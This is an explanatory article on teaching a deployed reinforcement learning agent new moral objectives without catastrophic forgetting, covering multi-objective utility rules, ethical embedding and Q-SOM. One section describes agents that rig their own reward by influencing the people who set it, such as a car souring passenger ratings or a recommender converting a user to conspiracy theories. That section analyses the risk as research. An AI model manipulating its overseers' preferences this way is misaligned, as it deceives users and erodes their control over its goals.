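# Adding new moral objectives to a deployed reinforcement learning agent without losing what it has learned

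## The problem: a trained agent, a new moral objective and the risk of forgetting

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, and a reward function written by its designers returns a number for each action. Over many trials, the agent comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward. Anything the reward function leaves out does not influence its behaviour. That is tolerable until the agent is in use and people start to care about something the designers left out. The designers then have to add an objective to cover it, and they want the agent to keep doing its original job.

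Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, use a self-driving car as their running example. The car learns to steer and accelerate on a road network, and its reward covers speed, cost saving and comfort. They point out that as society changes, these three values may not cover a newer concern, such as environmental impact. The car should then learn the new objective and retain what it has already learned. Training a new car on all four objectives would avoid the risk of forgetting, but designers would have to repeat the whole training whenever people changed their minds, and they could do so only if they could still measure all the old objectives.

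Machine ethics, the field that tries to build systems whose behaviour people would accept as ethical, has treated continuous learning as a requirement for some years. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) compared ten implementations on seven criteria, including continuous learning, because a long-lived system has to adapt to the humans around it as "all social mores are subject to change". The only one to meet this criterion was a 2015 proposal by Stuart Armstrong for agents that acquire their values as they go, and the comparison records no test of it in simulation or with users. The only reinforcement learning system among the ten did not meet the criterion. Nallur did not think the matter urgent, since few systems lived long enough for social mores to change during their use, but he expected it to matter for a system deployed among several communities.

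Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, explain why adaptation was so rare. Systems built on explicit ethical rules have fixed knowledge. Systems that learn from examples, such as ethicists' verdicts on past cases, would probably need new examples and retraining from scratch. Reinforcement learning looks more promising because designers can change the reward function while the agent runs, and the agent can keep learning from the new rewards. Their own algorithms, Q-SOM and Q-DSOM, learn this way. However, continuing to learn does not by itself ensure that the agent retains what it learned under the old reward function.

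### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

At every step the car is in some *state*, which includes its speed, its position and, say, a speed bump forty metres ahead. It takes an *action*, such as braking, and receives a *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The rewards for good driving often come late, so the agent tries to maximise the sum of all future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps ahead counts for about 0.73 now.

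Many methods work by estimating that discounted sum directly. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, keeps a table with one Q-value for every pair of state and action, and corrects one entry after each step:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

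Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward that followed and s′ the state the car ended up in. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value available from s′. The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate.

Suppose the table gives braking before the bump a value of 4. The car brakes, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a state whose best action has a value of 5. With γ = 0.9, the bracket equals 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so this one experience suggests that 4 was too low. With α = 0.1, the new entry is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 4.15. The estimate has moved a tenth of the way from 4 to 5.5, and further experience will move it again.

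The reward measures how good the agent's action was but does not show which action would have been best. The agent therefore has to *explore*, or try actions that its current estimates rank lower. Otherwise it may keep braking at every bump without discovering something better. Exploring carries little risk in a simulator, but a car already on the road explores with passengers aboard. If the car has stopped exploring, it has no good way to find out what a new objective requires.

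The reward of 1 in the worked step combines judgements about speed, cost and comfort. In the example from Deschamps and colleagues, braking at the bump earns −0.4 for speed, 0.4 for cost saving and 2.1 for comfort, while accelerating earns 5, −0.2 and −1. These are *vector* rewards, with one component for each objective. The passenger is in no hurry, watches the budget and has a bad back, so the objectives are weighted by importance, with 0.1 for speed, 0.5 for cost saving and 0.4 for comfort. Multiplying each component by its weight and adding the results gives 1 for braking and 0 for accelerating. These single numbers are *scalar* rewards, the only kind ordinary Q-learning needs.

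A scalar reward loses information about the separate objectives. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has smashed a vase. If the robot used a single scalar value, it could explain why it did not swerve only by reporting that swerving would have lowered that value by 3.451. With separate components, its owner could see that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then decide whether the robot had misjudged the risk or the designers had misjudged its importance. Separate components also help when an objective is added, because old records of comfort and cost keep their meaning, whereas an old scalar total is out of date once the formula behind it changes.

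### How new learning damages old learning

In catastrophic forgetting, new learning sharply reduces an agent's performance on what it learned earlier. No table can list every state a real car might meet, so large systems replace the table with a neural network, which computes its estimates from adjustable numbers called parameters. The same parameters affect many estimates, so changing them to improve one estimate can make others worse.

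A toy network with two parameters, u and v, shows how forgetting can happen. The car uses it to predict the discomfort of a hard stop as u and the energy wasted by the same stop as u + v. The true figures are 2 and 6. Training on comfort sets u to 2 and leaves v at 0. The designers then add the environmental objective and train on that alone. The energy prediction starts at 2, so it is 4 too low. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the error. Here u and v have the same effect, so both rise by 2. The energy prediction is now correct, at 4 + 2 = 6, but the discomfort prediction has risen from 2 to 4, although the true figure is still 2.

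Setting u to 2 and v to 4 would have got both energy and comfort right, and that setting was available throughout. Training missed it because the errors on energy carried no information about comfort. Larger networks forget in much the same way. In *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025) describe how, without some protective mechanism, training on a new task changes parameters that had been right for earlier ones. The damage is worst when the new task needs very different internal representations.

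Freezing u would have saved the toy car, since v alone would then have climbed to 4. Freezing both parameters would have stopped the car from learning anything about energy. And if the car gets softer brakes next year, a frozen u will be wrong and can't be corrected. Researchers call this tension between keeping existing knowledge (stability) and being able to learn more (plasticity) the stability–plasticity dilemma. An agent can lose plasticity even when nothing is frozen. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) describe both catastrophic forgetting and a gradual *loss of plasticity*, in which accumulated changes to earlier learning make a network steadily worse at learning anything further. They also stress that stability is different from immutability. A change undermines stability only if it harms an ability the agent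 still needs, and overwriting a parameter or a prediction may not do so.

Even agents that store each estimate as a separate table entry can forget. Meinert and colleagues cite work by Anand and Precup showing that a tabular agent must overwrite its earlier estimates to track current conditions, and that it loses accuracy on the current task if it preserves them. In Q-learning, each correction keeps a share of 1 − α of the old entry. If α is 0.1 and the new reward pulls the entry steadily towards a new value, the old estimate keeps only about a tenth of its influence after 22 corrections. The table has room for one number per state and action, so it cannot hold separate estimates for the old and new rewards. Extra capacity helps only if there is a way to decide which estimates to keep and which to update to match current conditions.

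### What the car can lose

"Forgetting" covers several kinds of damage, and a remedy for one may not fix another. The car may lose its knowledge of how the world works, such as how far it rolls on a wet road or what other drivers do at a junction. It may keep that knowledge but lose the skill of driving. Or it may still drive well but stop giving weight to comfort.

Knowledge of the world ought to be the safest of these, because a new moral objective changes what people want from the car but not the physics of the road. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested almost this condition in *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents learn an explicit model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and they face a series of tasks with different rewards in a world whose rules stay the same. An agent that learned to reach a point in one room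 and then a point in a second room, without access to its earlier data, forgot almost everything about the first room. This result may not transfer directly to the car, because each task was designed to expose the agent to a different part of the world, while a car with a fourth objective still drives the same roads and keeps gathering evidence about them. The car would risk forgetting whatever the new objective leads it to avoid. If it gives up hard acceleration to save energy, it collects no more data on hard acceleration, which it may one day need to get out of the way of a lorry.

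An agent can lose a skill while keeping the knowledge behind it. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, measured the two separately in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its world and trains its acting part on experience imagined inside that model. The agent learned four small grid puzzles in sequence and stored all its past experience for reuse. By the end, its score on the second puzzle had dropped to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs, against a pass mark of 0.6. But the model could still tell rewarded steps from unrewarded ones in that puzzle about as well as when it had just learned it (0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times as well in the three runs). Nijjer then froze the model and retrained only the acting part to imitate its own best imagined attempts. The agent regained the skill in all three runs without any new steps in the real environment, which is good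 evidence that the model had kept the knowledge throughout.

The stored experience mattered a great deal. In a simpler test with two puzzles and no stored experience, the score on the first puzzle fell from 0.96 to 0.27 or below in every run. Freezing the acting part did not prevent this, because the internal representations it relied on kept changing. These results come from three runs per condition on toy puzzles, and Nijjer makes no claim about larger domains. But they suggest that protecting only the car's model of the road, or only its driving policy, is not enough.

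Loss of an earlier objective is harder to notice, because a car can arrive on time and avoid collisions while hurting the passenger's back. The risk of loss is greatest when the agent no longer receives a reward for that objective. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal*, give the example of a car that should keep to the middle lane even after the sensors that measured this have failed and the reward has stopped. In one of their experiments, a simulated ant-like robot learned two objectives together, then continued training without the reward for one of them, moving in a particular direction. Without special protection, performance on that objective fell by about half. The same could happen to a moral objective, because the training method does not treat moral objectives differently, and nothing in it preserves an objective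 that no longer contributes to the reward.

### The same road, a different best action

Researchers have studied forgetting mostly on sequences of unrelated tasks. In *continual reinforcement learning*, where an agent keeps adapting as its tasks, rewards or surroundings change, the usual test has been a series of video games or simulated robots. Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Same State, Different Task* that such sequences leave out a difficulty, because the games look different. An agent can tell from the screen which game it is playing, so a single policy can in principle hold the right behaviour for all of them.

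If only the reward changes, the agent can't tell from the screen which task it faces. Kessler and colleagues use a grid of four rooms in which the agent always starts from the same spot. The goal is in the room below in one task and in the room to the left in the other, so the same observation requires a different move in each. They call this *interference* and distinguish it from forgetting, though it can also cause forgetting. To isolate it, they trained a network on images of two handwritten digits, first to name the top digit and then the bottom one. With a single output, the network forgot almost all of the first task, even with established methods for preventing forgetting. Giving each task its own output solved the problem.

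Kessler's agent pursues one goal at a time, so it can keep two policies and work out which one applies. The car cannot do this, because at each bump it has to choose a single action that serves all four objectives.

The table below extends the speed bump example with a new action, coasting, in which the car lifts off the accelerator early and rolls over the bump a little faster than a braking car would. It also adds an objective for the environment. The braking and accelerating figures for the first three objectives come from Deschamps and colleagues, but the coasting row and the environment column are invented for illustration. The new objective has a weight of 0.2, and the three old weights shrink by a fifth to make room for it.

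| Action | Speed | Cost saving | Comfort | Environment | Total, old reward | Total, new reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | −0.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Accelerate | 5 | −0.2 | −1 | −2 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Coast | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The car should brake at the bump under the old reward but coast under the new one, which lowers comfort there from 2.1 to 1.4. The designers intended this drop. A method that perfectly preserved the old behaviour would keep the car braking and so fail to meet the new objective, even if it scored well on a memory test.

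A lower score on an old objective is therefore ambiguous. The car may have given up some comfort for a worthwhile gain on the new objective, or it may have lost the ability to drive smoothly and gained nothing. This ambiguity hardly arises with unrelated tasks, since learning a second video game gives an agent no reason to play the first one worse. Whoever evaluates the car has to find out whether it gained anything by giving up comfort, and cannot tell from a single scalar return.

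Before 2024, researchers had worked on parts of this problem. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) let the weights on the objectives change over time. For example, if fuel becomes more expensive, a shorter journey may no longer be worth the extra consumption, and the agent should adjust by drawing on policies it has already learned. The list of objectives stays fixed, so the agent can give more weight to fuel and less to speed, but it cannot take on a new objective. Continual reinforcement learning and the Q-SOM family allow the reward function itself to change, but they use a single scalar reward. One could add environmental impact to that scalar and let the agent adapt, an approach that Deschamps and colleagues call naive. It loses the separate components that would show what the car had traded away.

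Deschamps and colleagues wrote that they knew of no study of reward vectors that vary in size, such as one that grows from three components to four and perhaps later to five. A network built for three objectives, with one Q-value as output and one weight as input for each, has no place for a fourth. The agent must also learn the new component without damaging its estimates for the other three. Deschamps and colleagues noted that Hayes and colleagues had already listed adding objectives among the main tasks for future work. In August 2024, the same year as the Deschamps paper, Li and colleagues published CORe3, a method for objectives that arrive over time.

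## Defining the new objective and its weight against the old ones

The car's designers have to specify what has changed before they choose a learning method. "The car should care about the environment" could mean several things, and some require far more retraining than others.

A new moral concern may require a new objective, in which case the car needs a fourth reward component and a way to measure it, such as energy used per kilometre. It may instead require only new weights on the objectives the car already has. If cost saving mostly measures fuel, giving it a higher weight might be enough, and a network that takes the weights as an input may need little retraining. Some changes fall in between. Hayes and colleagues describe a traffic-control agent with a single objective for pollution. After a map of the resulting pollution shows high levels around a school, the designers split the objective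 into one for the whole city and one for sensitive places.

The change may also be a hard limit. A weight only penalises bad behaviour, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give the example of a robot sent to buy something, which should never steal it instead. It is not obvious that any finite weight can ensure this, but they found a way to calculate one that does, under conditions described below.

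Finally, the change may remove a reward instead of adding one. A weight of zero is right if designers have dropped the objective because nobody cares about it any more, but not if they have lost its reward because a sensor failed, as in the lane-keeping example of Li and colleagues.

### Old rewards and old experience

The designers should therefore check whether the car can still measure each old objective and what records they have. Hayes and colleagues suggest keeping an archive of the agent's experience and using it to learn the new objective offline, without further contact with the real environment.

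For the car, each record in the archive would hold a state, an action, the reward vector and the next state. One record might show the car braking at a speed bump and receiving (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) for speed, cost saving and comfort. The designers work out an environmental score of, say, −1 from the energy use logged at that moment, and relabel the record as (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1, −1). Once they have relabelled the whole archive, the car can learn from four-part rewards for journeys it made when rewards had only three parts.

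This works only if the logs contain whatever the new objective depends on, such as energy use or brake wear. The archive also covers only what the car did, so if the car always braked at bumps, its estimate for coasting over one would be an extrapolation. Hayes and colleagues propose the archive as a direction for research, without an experiment. They also mention a way to prepare for objectives that nobody has thought of yet. During its original training, the agent picks out states that look very different from the rest and gives itself rewards for reaching them. If someone later attaches an objective to such a state, the agent will already have had some training in reaching it.

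### Who sets the weights

In practice, an engineer often sets the weights by adjusting the reward until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this engineer has to guess both what the people responsible want and how changing the reward will change behaviour. The effect on behaviour is hard to predict. For example, doubling the reward for a power plant's output does not mean that the trained agent will produce twice the power.

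Some researchers would rather have the agent learn a set of policies that balance the objectives differently, so that the people responsible can compare outcomes instead of weights. For a reservoir, those people might be a local council or a government. Hayes and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm's estimates of its own policies' values can be noisy or biased. They recommend evaluating every policy separately and thoroughly before anyone chooses.

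The passenger seems the right person to set the car's weight on comfort, but it is less clear that they should set the weight on pollution that other people breathe. Deschamps and colleagues acknowledge that a user's preferences can be incompatible with the norms an agent ought to follow, and a utility function does not determine which should take priority.

### What a weight of 0.2 does

A utility function turns a vector of rewards into one number. The simplest kind is linear, a weighted sum like the one in the speed bump example. There, the passenger's weights of 0.1 for speed, 0.5 for cost saving and 0.4 for comfort gave totals of 1 for braking and 0 for accelerating.

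Now add an environmental component with weight w, and multiply the old weights by 1 − w so that all four still sum to 1. Call the environmental scores e_B for braking and e_A for accelerating. The new totals are

braking: (1 − w) × 1 + w × e_B

accelerating: (1 − w) × 0 + w × e_A

Accelerating scores higher when w × (e_A − e_B) is greater than 1 − w. At w = 0.2, its environmental advantage, e_A − e_B, has to exceed 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

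All the environmental scores here are invented. In the earlier table, braking scored −1 and accelerating −2, so accelerating had no environmental advantage and could not win at any weight. Suppose instead that slowing down and speeding up again wastes a lot of energy, so braking scores −3 and accelerating scores 1.5. Accelerating then has an advantage of 4.5 and wins 0.3 to 0.2. If accelerating scores only 0.5, its advantage is 3.5 and braking wins 0.2 to 0.1.

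The same reasoning applies to any pair of actions. If one action leads by G under the old weights and the other leads by D on the new objective, the choice flips when w exceeds G / (G + D). In the earlier table, braking led coasting by 0.16 under the old weights, while coasting led by 1.5 on the environmental objective, so the car switches to coasting once w passes 0.16 / 1.66, or about 0.1. A small weight can change behaviour wherever two actions scored nearly the same under the old weights, which is also where switching lowers the old score least.

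Giving the environment a weight of 0.2 also requires deciding which old weights to reduce. Shrinking them all in proportion keeps their ratios, so comfort still counts four times as much as speed. If the designers take the whole 0.2 from comfort instead, the weights become 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. Braking's lead on the old objectives then falls from 0.8 to 0.38, and accelerating needs an environmental advantage of only 1.9 to overtake braking. The units also matter. If the designers switch from kilograms of carbon dioxide to grams without changing the weight, the environmental scores grow a thousandfold and dominate the other objectives.

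### Rules other than a weighted sum

A weighted sum lets a gain on one objective make up for a loss on another at a fixed rate, however large the loss. Adding a new objective this way therefore sets no minimum for performance on the old ones.

The *product rule* multiplies the scores, with exponents if some objectives matter more than others. If comfort halves, environmental performance has to double to make up for it, and a comfort score close to zero pulls the total towards zero even when the other scores are high. This protects both old and new objectives from neglect. But the rule makes sense only for positive scores, since two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. The designers would first have to shift the speed-bump rewards onto a positive scale, and their choice of zero point would affect which action scores highest.

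A *threshold rule* sets a minimum for some objectives and maximises another among the policies that meet every minimum. Performance on an old objective may then fall, but only as far as its minimum. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends giving each moral value its own reward component, and mentions choosing policies that reach a minimum on each. Every minimum the designers add rules out more policies, and eventually there may be none left.

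A *lexicographic rule* ranks the objectives and uses a lower one only to break ties on those above it. Putting the new objective at the top can make the agent give up almost all of its performance on the old ones, while putting it at the bottom means it will rarely matter, because exact ties are rare. Hayes and colleagues describe a softer version with *slack*, in which the agent may give up a limited amount of the higher objective to gain on a lower one.

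The table below applies these rules to three invented policies, each scored out of 10. The smooth policy gets 9 for comfort and 1 for the environment, the balanced policy gets 4 for both, and the frugal policy gets 1 for comfort and 9 for the environment.

| Rule | Policy selected | Comfort | Environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort only (before the change) | Smooth | 9 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, environment at 0.2 | Smooth | 9 | 1 |
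| Weighted sum, environment at 0.6 | Frugal | 1 | 9 |
| Product | Balanced | 4 | 4 |
| Comfort of at least 3, then most environment | Balanced | 4 | 4 |
| Environment first, comfort breaks ties | Frugal | 1 | 9 |
| Comfort first, environment breaks ties | Smooth | 9 | 1 |
| Comfort first, with a slack of 5 | Balanced | 4 | 4 |

No weighted sum selects the balanced policy. At equal weights it scores 4 while the other two score 5, and at any other weights one of those two scores more than 5. Yet neither of them beats it on both objectives. Deschamps and colleagues point out that such compromises exist in general. They belong to the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that no other policy matches on every objective and beats on at least one, but no choice of weights selects them. If designers raised the environmental weight gradually, comfort would stay at 9 until the weight reached 0.5 and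 then drop to 1, rather than falling gradually as they may expect.

### Good on average, or good every day

A car that alternated between the smooth and frugal policies would average 5 on both objectives, higher than the balanced policy's 4. Whether that makes it better depends on whether the utility function is applied before or after averaging.

*Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a passenger who wants at least a certain level of both speed and comfort every day. The car drives as fast as it can for half the year and as comfortably as it can for the other half. Its average speed and comfort over the year are excellent, but the passenger is not satisfied on any day.

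To put invented numbers on it, let the fast half score 9 for speed and 1 for comfort, and the comfortable half the reverse. The passenger's utility is 1 if both scores are at least 4, and 0 otherwise. The average scores are 5 and 5, so the utility of the average is 1. But the utility of each day is 0, so the average utility is also 0. If G is the vector of total rewards from one run, u the utility function and E the average over runs, the two criteria are

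utility of average returns: u(E[G])

average utility of returns: E[u(G)]

Researchers call the first *scalarised expected returns* (SER) and the second *expected scalarised returns* (ESR). The two always give the same value for a weighted sum. With equal weights, every day in the example has a utility of 5, and so does the average. The two values can differ under the other rules.

Hayes and colleagues use a commuter to illustrate the choice. If the employer is relaxed about starting times, an early day can make up for a late one, and the utility of the average is the right measure. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to succeed on its own. Either case could apply to a moral objective. Carbon emissions add up over the year, so an annual average is reasonable, but a gentle journey on Tuesday does not undo a painful one on Monday. For an agent whose preferences keep changing,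 Deschamps and colleagues rule out the utility of the average, because a run judged by one utility function cannot compensate for a run judged by another.

### Rewards that must continue after training

Thresholds and products have a practical drawback. If the passenger is entitled to a minimum of comfort on every trip, the right action halfway through depends on how rough the first half was, so the car has to keep a running total of its rewards and choose its actions partly on that basis.

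*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) points out that an agent whose state is augmented with its past rewards generally still needs its reward signal after its policy is fixed, which earlier work had missed. In the paper's example, an agent's first step gives a reward of either (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random and leads to the same state in both cases. The agent then chooses between a second reward of (4, 0) and one of (0, 4), and its utility is the smaller of its totals for the two objectives. If the agent can observe the first reward, it chooses the opposite one and always gets a utility of 4. If it can observe only its current state, it chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2.

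Single-objective agents don't have this problem. Designers can train them with extra instruments, such as motion-capture sensors and accelerometers, and leave the instruments out of the product. Vamplew and Foale suggest replacing the missing rewards with the predictions of a learned model. This has to happen before the policy is trained. In the example, the model predicts (2, 2) for the first step, the average of the two possible rewards. That doesn't help the agent choose the second step, so it would still average 2. If another route gave a certain (3, 3), the agent should take it only if it won't receive real rewards. So if the car will be sold without its comfort sensors, its designers should train it on the model's predictions from the start.

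A running total of past rewards doesn't help the agent choose an action if the agent always reaches a given state with the same total, as happens when nothing in the environment is random. The agent also doesn't need the total if the objectives are combined in a weighted sum, because past rewards then add the same amount to every option. This is a good reason to prefer a weighted sum if it can express what people want.

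### Calculating a weight that guarantees ethical behaviour

A weighted sum can even enforce a strict priority, if the weight is large enough. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use this fact in a method called *ethical embedding*. They keep the reward for the agent's original job separate from an ethical reward. The ethical reward covers both the agent's moral duties and actions that are praiseworthy but not required, such as acts of charity. The agent then trains on

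job reward + w × ethical reward

The task is to find a weight w for which the best policy behaves as ethically as possible and, subject to that, does its job as well as possible. The job reward keeps a weight of 1, so w can be greater than 1.

In the running example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can quickly throw the rubbish aside, which may hurt another agent, or take the time to carry it to a bin. Suppose, using invented numbers, that throwing it aside brings a job return of 10 and an ethical return of −5, while using the bin brings 7 and 0. If w is the weight on the ethical return, using the bin has the higher combined return when 7 is greater than 10 − 5w, so w must exceed 0.6. A full calculation has to make this comparison for every competing policy and every state, and w must be large enough for the most demanding case.

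*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applied the method to a simulated bridge, using one ethical reward about pushing people and another about rescuing them from the water. The agent trained for 30,000 episodes with an ethical weight of 3.45. It learned that it could save someone without rushing over in advance, so it carried on with its own task until the person had fallen in. The study's own agent, by contrast, reasons explicitly about its duties and gives one duty strict priority over the other.

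Ethical embedding behaves like a lexicographic rule with ethics at the top, so the agent pursues speed, cost saving and comfort only where this doesn't compromise the ethical objective. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' guarantee assumes that ethical behaviour is possible in the environment. It applies to the best policy for the combined reward, which a trained agent may only approximate, and it is only as good as the ethical reward. A weight calculated for three objectives may also be too small once there are four, because the new one changes the returns being compared. If the car already has moral objectives, the designers need a method that handles several of them. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) provides the theory and algorithms for aligning an agent with multiple moral values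 while it pursues its own objective.

### When the agent can influence the people who set its objectives

All of these rules take people's preferences as given, but a deployed car can influence the preferences it is supposed to follow. If the operator adjusts the weights according to passenger ratings, a car that makes every low-energy trip unpleasant could turn the ratings against the environmental objective, which would make its reward easier to earn. This can happen without anyone intending it if the car's training counts the rewards that come after the weights change.

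*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their reward function while already acting to maximise it. It calls such a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy changes the reward function it can expect to end up with, and *unriggable* otherwise. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not alter.

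In one example, a child chooses a career by asking a parent. The agent moves around a small grid, where it gets 10 for reaching the money if the right career is banker, or 1 for reaching the stethoscope if it is doctor. It loses 0.1 with every step. In one version, the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent walks to the mother and back before taking the money, and ends with 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored higher under both reward functions, but the banker reward would not have applied in full. In another version, both parents would say "doctor". Until the agent asks one of them, its reward is an even mixture of the two functions, so it avoids both parents and takes the money. This scores 4.9 under the mixture but −0.1 under the doctor reward, where it could have scored 0.9.

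They prove two main results. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of possible environments, that leads to the same optimal behaviour. The other result shows how bad rigging can get. A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal agent choose a course that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. (The relabelling has to be affine, which means that it preserves weighted averages.)

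The proposed counterfactual remedy is to have the agent maximise the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed some fixed default policy, such as staying switched off. The agent's current actions cannot change that reward function. In the grid, agents built this way did not make these mistakes. But Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if humans can modify a learning process at run time, it will almost certainly be riggable, and that avoiding this requires settling a great deal in advance. This is a problem for anyone who wants to add an objective that nobody foresaw.

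The warning applies more to a car that keeps learning on the road while passenger feedback keeps changing its reward. If the designers instead choose the new objective without using the car's own feedback and retrain it once, offline, training cannot reward the car for influencing their choice.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which preferences should count if the preferences themselves change. In their model, the agent's actions can alter both the world and a person's state of mind, and each state of mind has its own reward function. They call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have.

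For example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first one at −100 but, once converted, rates each later one at 100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him produces a net gain from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases with two reward functions, no randomness and an irreversible change. They compare the best average reward available without the change, as rated by the original person, with an average available after it, as rated by the changed person. If the second is higher by some margin, every optimal policy over a long enough period influences the person. Planning over shorter periods does not reliably prevent this, because some influence, such as clickbait, increases reward immediately.

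They then compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences count, and find a flaw in each. Judging the agent by people's current preferences at every moment, or by the preferences they end up with, rewards it for influencing those preferences. Judging it by their initial preferences tends to lock those in, so the car would serve speed, cost and comfort forever, and the agent may still have reason to influence people. In their example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and an assistant faithful to his original wish would push him into it. The assistant cannot alter what Derek originally wished, so a reward function can be uninfluenceable in Armstrong's sense and still lead the agent to influence the person.

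Another of the eight approaches evaluates the system by the preferences people would have developed without it. This is close to Armstrong's counterfactual remedy. It allows for natural change, but it gives up the chance for the system to help people improve their views faster, and it still fails in Derek's case. Treating one set of preferences as correct requires someone to choose that set. Looking only one step ahead makes the system less capable and still permits clickbait. Forbidding all influence often leaves the system no option but to do nothing.

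The last proposal, Carroll and colleagues' own, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. It then picks an accepted policy that cannot be improved under one of these reward functions without getting worse under another. This too is very cautious, and in Bob's case it permits only inaction. The examples are simple constructions that prove these failures can occur, but they do not measure how often they occur with real people. Carroll and colleagues think the same model could describe the changing preferences of a whole society, but they leave that to later work.

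The speed bump example already raises this difficulty. Here "doing nothing" means leaving the car unchanged, and the question is whether people with the old values and people with the new values would both accept the update. The update replaces braking with coasting, which scores worse under the old weights and better under the new ones, so people with the old values would reject it and people with the new values would want it. The designers therefore cannot make the update without deciding that the new values take precedence.

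## How Q-SOM and Q-DSOM learn when the reward changes

The simplest way to teach a running agent a new reward function is to switch the agent to that function and let it keep learning. Chaput and colleagues designed Q-SOM and Q-DSOM for this situation. Both algorithms use a single scalar reward, so a new moral objective reaches the agent only as a change in the number it receives after each action.

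Ordinary Q-learning can't do this alone when states and actions are continuous, because its table would need infinitely many rows and columns. Rounding doesn't help much. In an example from Chaput and colleagues, an agent decides how much energy to consume and how much to buy, each between 0 and 1,000 watt-hours. Even in whole watt-hours, it would have 1,001 × 1,001, or over a million, possible actions to try.

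Q-SOM therefore has the agent learn a coarse version of both spaces. One map divides the states into a small number of regions, and another holds a small number of actions. The Q-table then needs only one row per region and one column per action.

### Smith's robot

The idea comes from work Andrew Smith did at the University of Edinburgh and published in 2002. The university's lecture notes *Combining Kohonen Nets and Reinforcement Learning* (2007) describe how Smith tested it on a simulated wheeled robot that had to avoid obstacles using six sensors and two motors. In the simpler version, a 5 × 5 map sorted the sensor readings, and the robot chose between turning left, turning right and going forward. In the fuller version, a second map held the motor commands. The robot picked a command, added a small random amount to it, and adjusted the second map towards the altered command only if the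 result was better than expected.

In his thesis, *Dynamic Generalisation of Continuous Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Smith concludes that the method is reliable in non-stationary environments. He also warns that ordinary neural networks may have trouble there because their parameters are shared. Each unit in a map covers one region, so learning in that region need not disturb distant ones.

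But Smith's robot still explored less and learned more slowly over time. Chaput and colleagues removed this slowdown, changed how the agent explores, and applied the method to actions made up of six numbers instead of two. They also added a second algorithm, Q-DSOM, which uses a different kind of map.

### Ordinary and dynamic maps

A self-organizing map is a grid of units, each of which stores a vector of the same length as the data. When a data point D arrives, the algorithm finds the unit u whose vector is closest to it. It then moves that unit towards D and moves the unit's neighbours on the grid by smaller amounts:

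new W_v = W_v + α × θ(u, v) × (D − W_v)

Here W_v is the vector stored by unit v, α is the learning rate, and θ is the neighbourhood function. A common choice for θ is the bell-shaped curve that Calba, Dutech and Fix (2021), in *Density Independent Self-organized Support for Q-Value Function Interpolation in Reinforcement Learning*, use:

θ(u, v) = exp(−d(u, v)² / 2σ²)

The distance d counts steps along the grid, regardless of how far apart the stored vectors are. The closest unit has d = 0 and θ = 1, so it moves the most. The width σ sets how quickly the effect fades with distance. Over many data points, neighbouring units come to represent similar data, and more of them gather where data points are common.

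In the usual version, α and σ both shrink over time so that the map settles. This is a problem if the world later changes, because a map whose learning rate is close to zero can hardly move. Nicolas Rougier and Yann Boniface proposed the dynamic self-organizing map in 2011 to avoid this. It has no settings that depend on time. The update is

new W_i = W_i + α × ‖D − W_i‖ × h(i, u, D) × (D − W_i)

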